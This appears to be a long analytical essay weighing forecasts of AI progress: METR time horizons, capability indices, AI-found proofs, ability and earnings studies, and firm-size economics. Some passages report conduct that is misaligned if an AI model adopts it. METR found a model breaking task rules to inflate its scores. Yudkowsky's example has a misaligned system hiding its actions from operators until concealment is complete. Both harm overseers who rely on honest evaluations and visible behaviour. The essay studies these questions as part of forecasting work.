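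Pope roughly calculates that culture would build up information more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survived them. The calculation assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so one person's brain makes about 1.26 billion adjustments in the time that evolution makes one.

This assumes that one adjustment in a brain achieves about as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured. Even if the assumption is off by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be over a hundred times as fast as natural selection.

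AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they soon delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with several times as much computing power as the last one. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even a perfect way to reuse their training would save little. Pope therefore sees no untapped source of progress in AI that could produce a jump like the one culture produced in humans.

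AI may have a smaller untapped source of progress than early humans had. A model can work out a good deal during a long task, but much of this is lost afterwards unless a person or the system itself saves it. A better way to keep such lessons would resemble the start of culture, but the gain should be far less than a hundred-thousandfold because models already begin with most of what humans have written down.

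Pope goes too far when he says that nothing else about the human leap needs explaining, since culture can accumulate only in minds that can absorb it. He accepts that AI could still rise quickly if AI systems took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, because people can already experiment with early versions of both.

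### Would engineers find the steps easier?

Even if Pope is right that the speed of the human rise doesn't predict the speed of AI, evolution might still put an upper limit on how hard it is to build greater intelligence. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each step towards greater intelligence easier than natural selection did. Selection depends on chance mutations, each of which may need hundreds of generations to spread, and every intermediate creature has to survive and breed. Engineers can change many parts at once, borrow a design from another field, and abandon a bad idea within a day. If natural selection got from apes to humans without stalling despite these constraints, engineers should be able to make similar progress without stalling.

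This is a good reason to think the steps are easier for engineers, but whether progress speeds up depends on how the effort required changes from one step to the next. Suppose natural selection needed 100 units of effort for each of seven steps, while engineers needed 1 unit for the first, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on up to 64 for the seventh. Every step would be easier for engineers, and they would finish all seven with 127 units instead of 700. But the effort they needed would double with each step, so it would be wrong to infer from evolution's steady pace that engineers would keep a steady pace too.

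The rise of humans and the rise of AI could easily follow different curves, because they face different constraints. Food and childbirth limited the growth of hominin brains. AI engineers need chips, data and some understanding of what they are building, and they tend to use up the easiest ideas first. Forecasters also most need evidence about progress beyond the human level, which the comparison doesn't provide. Evolution has never produced a mind far above that level, so its history sets no upper limit on how hard the further steps are.

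### Measuring the pace

AI researchers can now measure part of this directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

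OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The human time indicates a task's difficulty, and GPT-5 usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

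Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives the time that the longest horizon took to double.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |

Progress then exceeded at least one careful forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier prediction of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February, METR had already estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

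Cheating has made measurement harder still. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks, and METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had treated the human times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

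However, a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take people 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes probably does not explain the faster growth in 2025. Working back from GPT-5 at 135 days per doubling, the best systems were already past that range at the start of the year, with time horizons of roughly 45 minutes.

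METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original measure, which would be eightfold growth in a year, and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lags behind, as METR staff found none of the new tests for AI systems that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

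Ngo's worry about training fits these results well. AI has improved rapidly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but less at choosing a research direction, where success may take years to recognise. Earlier in November, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research and development.

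The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

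The index has no useful doubling time, because its zero point is arbitrary and a score of 174 does not mean twice the ability of 87. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has a version of this problem. Nobody knows whether five points at the top of an index represent as much improvement as five points lower down. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models correctly, but if that is all they can do, they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. METR's measure uses time, which means something outside the test, but an extra hour of task length is not a fixed amount of ability either.

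The clearest recent surprise is how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). A team had used results from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for this kind of work could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. A single ability can evidently be years ahead of its trend while the broad index rises by a few points.

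### Smooth scores and sudden effects

A steady rise in ability can make a system useful quite suddenly. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the job about 1% of the time. At 90% it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. An employer might see several years of useless systems and then one worth paying for, even though a researcher who scored each step would have seen steady improvement.

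Yudkowsky gives a more worrying example. A misaligned system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a good reason to behave, since its operators would probably notice the rest. Once it was sure it could hide everything, it could misbehave. Its behaviour would change abruptly even if its skill at hiding had grown gradually.

AI's practical effects can also grow more gradually than its abilities. Ngo points out that people can do the parts of a job that an AI system cannot, so a system with serious gaps may still be valuable. Animals don't have this kind of help. Rules and habits also delay practical effects. Yudkowsky observes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would help hardly anyone.

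Christiano's predictions in his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky look better so far than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and slow progress through the human range on many tasks. METR's measurements show AI systems progressing from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take many hours, with useful products along the way. Greenblatt found no very large jumps in 2025, even though companies trained several models on a much larger scale than before. Christiano also expected investment to grow rapidly, while Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep most profits, and so most investment, small until AI was powerful enough to get around it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

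Yudkowsky predicted jumps in what coding tools could do, but he also said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Any of these outcomes would therefore be only weak evidence for his view. He was more definite about the end of the process, where he expects that no earlier system will have nearly the same effect as the decisive one.

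Steady scores do not refute that. Yudkowsky notes that about an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. Similarly, self-improvement would die out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but not at 1.001, and an index that recorded only the factor would show a tiny, smooth change. Christiano replies that before any system could improve itself in a day, another would already have done so in a month. He also says that AI doubling the speed of AI research would be a warning sign. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that Anthropic may have reached that point.

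Christiano's view also allows for some jumps. He expected sudden progress when a large laboratory takes over a problem that only a few people had worked on, and he explains the leap in computer Go this way, since Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo. He would be surprised by a leap in a field where rivals were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Astra's result without written reasoning is closer to that kind of leap than AlphaGo was, but it is a leap on a set of tests, and Christiano's claim is about usefulness.

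Economic growth would be a better test. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve, and in his main scenario growth continues at around 5% until an AI system suddenly kills everyone. Growth has stayed ordinary so far, as Yudkowsky predicted, but Christiano would also expect that until AI does a much larger share of the world's work.

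## How much does greater ability gain a person or a machine?

A cleverer AI system is not necessarily more powerful. People of differing ability compete for the same jobs and political offices, so their careers show what extra ability brings when the surrounding society stays the same. Grace thinks it brings surprisingly little. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, does not have major influence in the world. She sees no reason to assume that a machine's lead in intelligence would outweigh its lack of money, allies and trust.

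### Test scores and pay

Sweden has unusually good evidence on how ability relates to pay, because its armed forces tested nearly all young men for decades and official records show what those men later earned. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched test scores to wages for 59,000 men. The two were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

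Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family advantages and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the theory they built on, in which an early success makes later successes more likely. Very able people still do well, but moderately able people who had a lucky start outnumber them at the top. For example, if 100 brilliant people each have a 10% chance of reaching the highest pay band, and 10,000 fairly clever people each have a 1% chance, the band will contain about 10 brilliant people and 100 fairly clever ones. Its average member will be only fairly clever, even though brilliance made success ten times as likely. The Swedish plateau therefore shows how clever high earners are, not how much a cleverer person can expect to earn.

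In Finland and Norway, men's average IQ scores rise with earnings without a plateau, and they rise fastest among the very top earners. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, which covers more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest-scoring men were among the top earners.

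In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft that covers only Finland, Terviö (2023) considered why Sweden's results might differ. Wage records may miss more of the income of well-paid people in one country than in the other. Swedish men also took the test before their military service began, so some future high earners may not have tried very hard. But the two countries' results are remarkably similar below the top tenth of earners, and he found no convincing reason for them to differ only within that top tenth. He also calculated average earnings at each test score and found that they rise all the way up, most steeply near the top.

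Even in Finland, most top earners are not exceptionally clever. The average score among the top 1% of earners was at the 80th percentile of the men tested, and only 29% of them scored in the highest of the test's nine bands.

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Yet for every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other men in management had a better combination than the median chief executive's and did not run a large company during the seven years of the study. The three traits together accounted for only about a tenth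 of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies received.

Clever people tend to come from richer families, so some of their success may be due to their parents. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) addressed this by comparing Swedish politicians with their siblings. The politicians were abler on average, and ability rose steadily from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. The politicians' parents had incomes and occupations much like everyone else's. Ability therefore seems to help people into office independently of family background, although siblings can also differ in health, schooling and ambition.

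Grace is right that ability is far from sufficient for power. But a society has few very powerful jobs and many able people, so most able people would not get one even if employers and voters chose on ability alone.

### Teenage mathematicians

Ability seems to matter more where success depends directly on solving problems. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed the careers of 4,710 people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth 42 points in total. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored 11 points more than another (one standard deviation in this group) could expect about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Scores on the hardest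 problems predicted later success best.

The differences were largest for the greatest achievements. Olympiad gold medallists who went on to earn a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. The exact multiple is uncertain because only about ten of the 4,710 contestants won one. But invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians show a similar pattern. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang report in *Finding Young Einsteins* that science competitions are also a powerful signal of talent.

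An Olympiad score reflects practice as well as natural ability, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much each contributes. They also found that opportunity matters a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They estimate that this gap is about as large as the effect of 13 Olympiad points, which is more than a standard deviation in scores.

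### What pay leaves out

An engineer who finds a way to save a million households £10 a year on heating creates £10 million of value annually. Her employer may give her a £5,000 raise. Once competitors copy the idea, most of the savings go to the households, and her salary is almost useless as a measure of how much her ability was worth to them.

This matters because invention depends heavily on ability. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. A study of wages would miss most of the benefit the cleverer group brought to others. Wages can also overstate what ability contributes. Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance surged without any improvement in its workers' talent.

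Forecasts of technological progress should therefore account for the value that inventors create for everyone, which their pay understates. But the risk that a misaligned system could gain power depends more on how much value it could keep for itself. The modest earnings of clever people are better evidence on that risk, and they support Grace's view.

### Are people too alike to tell?

One reply to Grace is that all humans have nearly the same intelligence, so comparing them reveals little about a mind far outside the human range. She tests this reply with chess, where Elo ratings allow a comparison across the whole range of skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, so the worst could expect about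 one win in 100,000 games. She puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at between 400 and 2,800 points. The human range could therefore be wider than the whole range below it. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

This is a good answer for chess but a weaker one for intelligence. The best and worst players differ enormously in how long they have practised, and two beginners with IQs of 100 and 130 would be much closer in skill. No human exceeds another in general ability by nearly as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.

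The comparison also leaves out everything above the human range. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating more than 300 points above that of any human player in history, and later programs are even stronger. If ratings for programs and people are comparable, Deep Rybka 3 would score at least 85% of the points on average against the best human player ever.

Chess does support Grace in another way, since a huge lead in one skill need not bring power outside it. World champions win prize money and fame, but they are subject to the law like anyone else.

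### When a small edge is enough

In many jobs, someone who is slightly better produces slightly more. A nurse who works 2% faster can treat about 2% more patients. In a contest, however, a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the outcome. The candidate with 51% of the vote wins the office, and the trader who spots a mispriced share first gets most of the profit.

Grace asks whether a lead in intelligence would eventually make up for a lack of other resources. She imagines Charlotte, who is cleverer than David but starts with less control over the world, and doesn't see why we should expect Charlotte to overtake him. A standard calculation about gambling suggests when she would. Charlotte and David start with 100 coins between them. The loser of each round gives the winner one coin, and they play until one of them has none left.

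| Charlotte's chance of winning each round | Chance that she ends with everything if she starts with 1 coin | If she starts with 10 coins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 51% | 4% | 34% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% |

If Charlotte has a 55% chance of winning each round and enough coins to survive some bad luck at the start, she will probably beat an opponent who starts with nine times as many coins. If she starts with only one coin, she will probably lose at the same odds.

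The game's result depends on David continuing to play. A real David who saw that he was losing could stop, change the rules or hire someone as clever as Charlotte to advise him. Grace imagines courts convicting about as many people as before when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. Still, the calculation shows that the small effect of intelligence on a single year's pay is poor evidence about a long series of contests between the same opponents.

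### Headroom

How far a machine could outdo people at a task also depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can always force a draw, even against a superintelligent opponent.

Everyday products may not have much room for improvement either. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they could be. A machine might invent better forks much faster than human designers do, but people would gain little from them.

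Some very hard tasks also leave little room for improvement. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast, and thinking harder cannot replace the missing measurements. Grace therefore expects that AI systems will probably not predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Computer scientists have also identified problems for which no method is likely to give good answers quickly.

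Headroom should be large where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, people could perhaps have predicted that machines would do arithmetic much faster than they could, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and arithmetic itself doesn't impose that limit. Grace says she seems to think about the economy using her intuitions about water, and about mathematics by picturing physical objects. A mind built for these subjects might do far better. Headroom is also large wherever finishing twice as fast is twice as valuable and thinking takes up most of the time.

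Contests don't fit this scheme well. There may be plenty of room to improve performance, since a machine can keep beating its opponents by larger margins, but the prize stays the same size. If shoe companies write much more persuasive advertisements, customers may learn to resist them, and the companies will have spent more money to sell the same number of shoes.

Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious. She imagines a world with little headroom, where AI brings a brief golden age of science that ends when the newly easy discoveries run out. Until recently, people could do little more than guess how much room there was above the best human scientists.

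### Problems that no human had solved

In 2026, results from AI systems began to settle this question for mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and it was among the most important open problems in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The system evidently did more than search through existing methods.

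The conjecture concerns how much fast methods for solving certain problems can be improved. One such problem is to divide the guests at a party between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Finding the best division is very slow for a large party, but a fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number of separated pairs. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most experts doubt. The same holds for many other problems. By proving the conjecture, an AI system did what human mathematicians had not managed, but its proof implies that nobody, including the system itself, is likely to do much better on these problems than humans already have.

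A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. They wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

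This result closely fits Grace's example of a level-10 problem, where a machine only slightly better than the best human surpasses all of humanity. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and adding more people of the same ability had not been enough. On problems like this, a small gain in ability can help more than a very large number of extra workers.

We can't tell from the proof how large the lead was, or how much of it came from insight. Stamina clearly helped, since a person writing 100 lines of Lean a day would need about 465 years to write 17 million. Insight also seems to have played a part. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Alpöge had guided the search there from a simpler mathematical setting, so the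 proof was the joint work of a person and a machine.

Grace argues that the lead of an AI system acting on its own should be measured against people who have the best AI tools. Alpöge with Claude is a much stronger opponent than Alpöge alone, and as long as people can use such systems, human performance will rise as the machines improve.

People have also gained less from the proof than they would have from a short one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but they often value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and those will be hard to extract from this one.

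*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for one of these problems, so the problems are not at level 10. The gain is in price and speed, which lets a physicist try dozens of ideas in the time that one used to take. Someone still had to choose the problems and state them precisely, and a score this close to perfect leaves almost no room to measure how much better the model is than the experts.

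None of these results gave an AI system any power of its own. Anyone can use the published proofs, and the first laboratory to solve a problem may not stay ahead for long. Williams reports that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger solution to another famous problem only two months after OpenAI released its solution.

### What intelligence has to wait for

Mathematics may be the field where intelligence helps most, because a mathematician needs little more than time to think, and a computer can check the result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered other fields in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He applied an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps less when another is scarce, as when an air force gets more pilots but no more planes. He then asked what else is needed for intelligence to be useful, and what would limit progress if intelligence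 became plentiful.

His list begins with the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must happen in order because each depends on the last. Missing data can also slow progress. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but a cleverer physicist could not choose between them without results from a larger accelerator. Human institutions add delays through laws, safety rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and nothing can travel faster than light.

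The gain from greater intelligence depends heavily on whether it can reduce the need for slow steps such as experiments. If a project needs four years of thinking and six years of experiments, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as its human colleagues would cut the total from ten years to just over six. If it could also design the experiments so well that half of them became unnecessary, the project would take about three years.

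Amodei thinks greater intelligence can often get around limits on research, given time. Better instruments let scientists learn more from each experiment, and simulations can replace some experiments. He therefore predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That would be a huge acceleration, but only about tenfold, even with millions of copies of a system cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His estimate is a judgement based on the history of biology, and no experiment has tested it.

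Software offers an early test of how much a gain at one step raises the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

This could happen if writing code were 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would then raise the number of releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it. Some of the extra code may instead have gone into larger releases, or into changes that few users wanted.

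The gap could narrow as companies reorganise their work or hand the remaining steps to AI systems too. But programmers don't have to wait for cells to divide or for anyone to build an accelerator, so if they lose this much of the gain between writing a program and releasing it, a chemist or biologist with equally capable AI tools may well lose even more at first.

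## What do corporations show about combining many minds?

A company like Boeing can design a modern airliner, which no single engineer could do. If thousands of people with ordinary abilities can do this together, an AI developer might gain great power by running thousands of copies of a system no cleverer than its own staff. Corporations are the most familiar case of many minds working under one management, and economists have long studied what firms gain from growing and what holds them back. Critics of the usual argument about AI risk also cite corporations, which outperform individuals at many tasks yet remain under human control.

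### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Economists often describe an economy as coordinated by prices. If shoes become scarce, their price rises and people make more of them without anyone giving an order. But inside a company, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone needs managers if prices can coordinate everybody.

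His answer was that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they often don't know in advance exactly what they will need. A shopkeeper who hires an assistant for a year can decide each morning what the assistant should do, which is much easier than negotiating a new contract for every task.

Coase then asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He suggested that each extra activity may cost more to organise than the last, and that managers may put people and equipment to the wrong use more often as the firm grows. Economists call these problems "diminishing returns to management". Workers and suppliers may also want more money from a large firm, because small firms have other attractions. A firm stops growing when organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying the result from outside. Suppose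 it costs £20 to arrange any job with an outside supplier, while managing the first job inside the firm costs £2, the second £4, and so on. The firm saves money on the first nine jobs and gains nothing by taking on the tenth.

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled what happens when orders pass through many layers of managers. If people at each level do 90% of what the level above wants, workers three levels below the boss do 73% of what the boss wants, and workers five levels below do 59%. If perfectly directed workers would produce £150 of value for every £100 of wages, workers three levels down would produce £109 and workers four levels down only £98, so the firm would lose money by adding the fourth level.

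Communication gets harder too. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form 499,500. So large firms send most information through managers, who have to shorten it. An engineer who knows about a fault may be several managers away from the person who could stop production.

### Are larger firms better?

Firms vary enormously in size, though competition should push most of them towards one size if these costs made that size best. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, used data on every tax-paying firm in the United States and found that a firm's chance of being larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Among a million firms with at least one worker each, this implies that about 100,000 have more than 10 workers, 1,000 have more than 1,000, and one has more than a million. Firms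 with 10 to 100 workers would then employ about as many people in total as firms with 1,000 to 10,000.

Later work has made the exact law less certain. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that other curves fit American firms better, even among the very largest. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (Santos and Cajueiro, 2024) finds that the law was a very good approximation in Brazil in every year from 1996 to 2020, though another curve sometimes fitted better. All three papers find that a few firms are vastly larger than the rest.

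Luck alone can produce giant firms, so their existence doesn't show that size brings growing advantages. Suppose 1,024 equally well-run firms start with ten workers each, and every few years each firm doubles or halves in size on the toss of a coin. After ten tosses, we should expect one firm to have doubled every time and to employ 10,240 people. *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008) shows mathematically how random growth, together with the birth and death of firms, can lead to Zipf's law. It concludes that very large firms owe more to random growth than to systematic returns. The wide spread of sizes also suggests that returns don't diminish steeply, since a firm of 10,000 people would be unlikely to survive if it were much less efficient than its small rivals.

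Larger firms produce more per worker. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2024 that small and medium-sized businesses in 16 countries were on average about half as productive as large ones. Large firms also pay more. Charles Brown and James Medoff estimated in 1989 that fairly large American employers paid 6 to 15% more than fairly small ones, though Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2018 that the premium had shrunk since the 1980s. These gaps probably overstate the effect of size, because a firm with an excellent product will both earn more per worker and grow, and large firms tend to give each worker more machinery.

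The older evidence on research favours small firms. *Science Indicators 1976*, a US government report, found that small firms had produced about 24 times as many major innovations per research dollar as large ones between 1953 and 1973. The true gap was probably smaller, because small firms often do research without recording it as such. Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper agreed in 1996 that larger firms get fewer innovations per dollar, but argued that this does not make them worse at research, because a large firm can apply an improvement to more of its output and so can profitably pursue less promising ideas.

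Large companies fund many ideas that a small company would drop, which lowers their average result per dollar. In Yudkowsky's example, a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1% would be a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger measured how strongly a firm's revenue responds to its research spending and concluded in 2020 that research is more productive in larger firms. Large groups therefore look worse when inventions are counted per dollar, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are worse at inventing things.

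Yudkowsky also wonders why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a ten-thousand-person corporation. He suggests that an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes" whom others allow to be important, and that everyone else holds back because they see no status to gain. He admits that this mechanism is not overwhelmingly plausible. A simpler explanation is that people remember the startups that succeeded. The fair comparison is between the corporation and a thousand ten-person startups, most of them unknown.

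### Kasparov against the World

Chess allows a more direct test, because a group and an individual can attempt the same task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played one game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Each side had about a day to choose each move. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four young players to advise the voters. One of them, Irina Krush, recalls in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that Kasparov had apparently suggested using juniors. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

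Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* treats Kasparov's game against a team that voted on its moves as a triumph of cooperation. None of the team's members was as strong as Kasparov, and on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, but for most of the game Kasparov often could not tell who was winning. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Krush, who was fifteen. She read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players, and kept a shared record of possible moves and the best replies to them, which stopped people from repeating one another's work. The team followed her advice on every move from 10 to 50. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had crushed an earlier team that lacked such coordination.

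Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Five thousand voters had about 5,000 times as many brain connections as Kasparov and still lost. Yudkowsky blamed the way people share their thoughts, since players had to put everything into words and the others had to work it out again from those words. A strong player could not copy her skill into the other voters. She also could not analyse a position, copy that state of mind into a hundred colleagues who would each examine a different continuation, and then merge their findings.

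Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he knew his opponents' thinking but they did not know his. Yudkowsky says this weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov also had help from other strong players and a computer program, as did the World Team.

The number of voters was a poor measure of the team's strength, because most of them could add nothing. One chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who sent her ideas, mattered far more than the crowd. He also pointed out that a day per move reduces a champion's usual advantage, since weaker players can look up openings and try moves on a real board. If he is right, the game was largely a contest between two small teams.

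The World Team lost because it failed to recognize the right move when one of its advisers proposed it. Later computer analysis showed that the team could still have drawn at move 54. The adviser Étienne Bacrot recommended a move that would have saved the game, but the voters followed Krush, whose move lost it.

### Many minds or better minds

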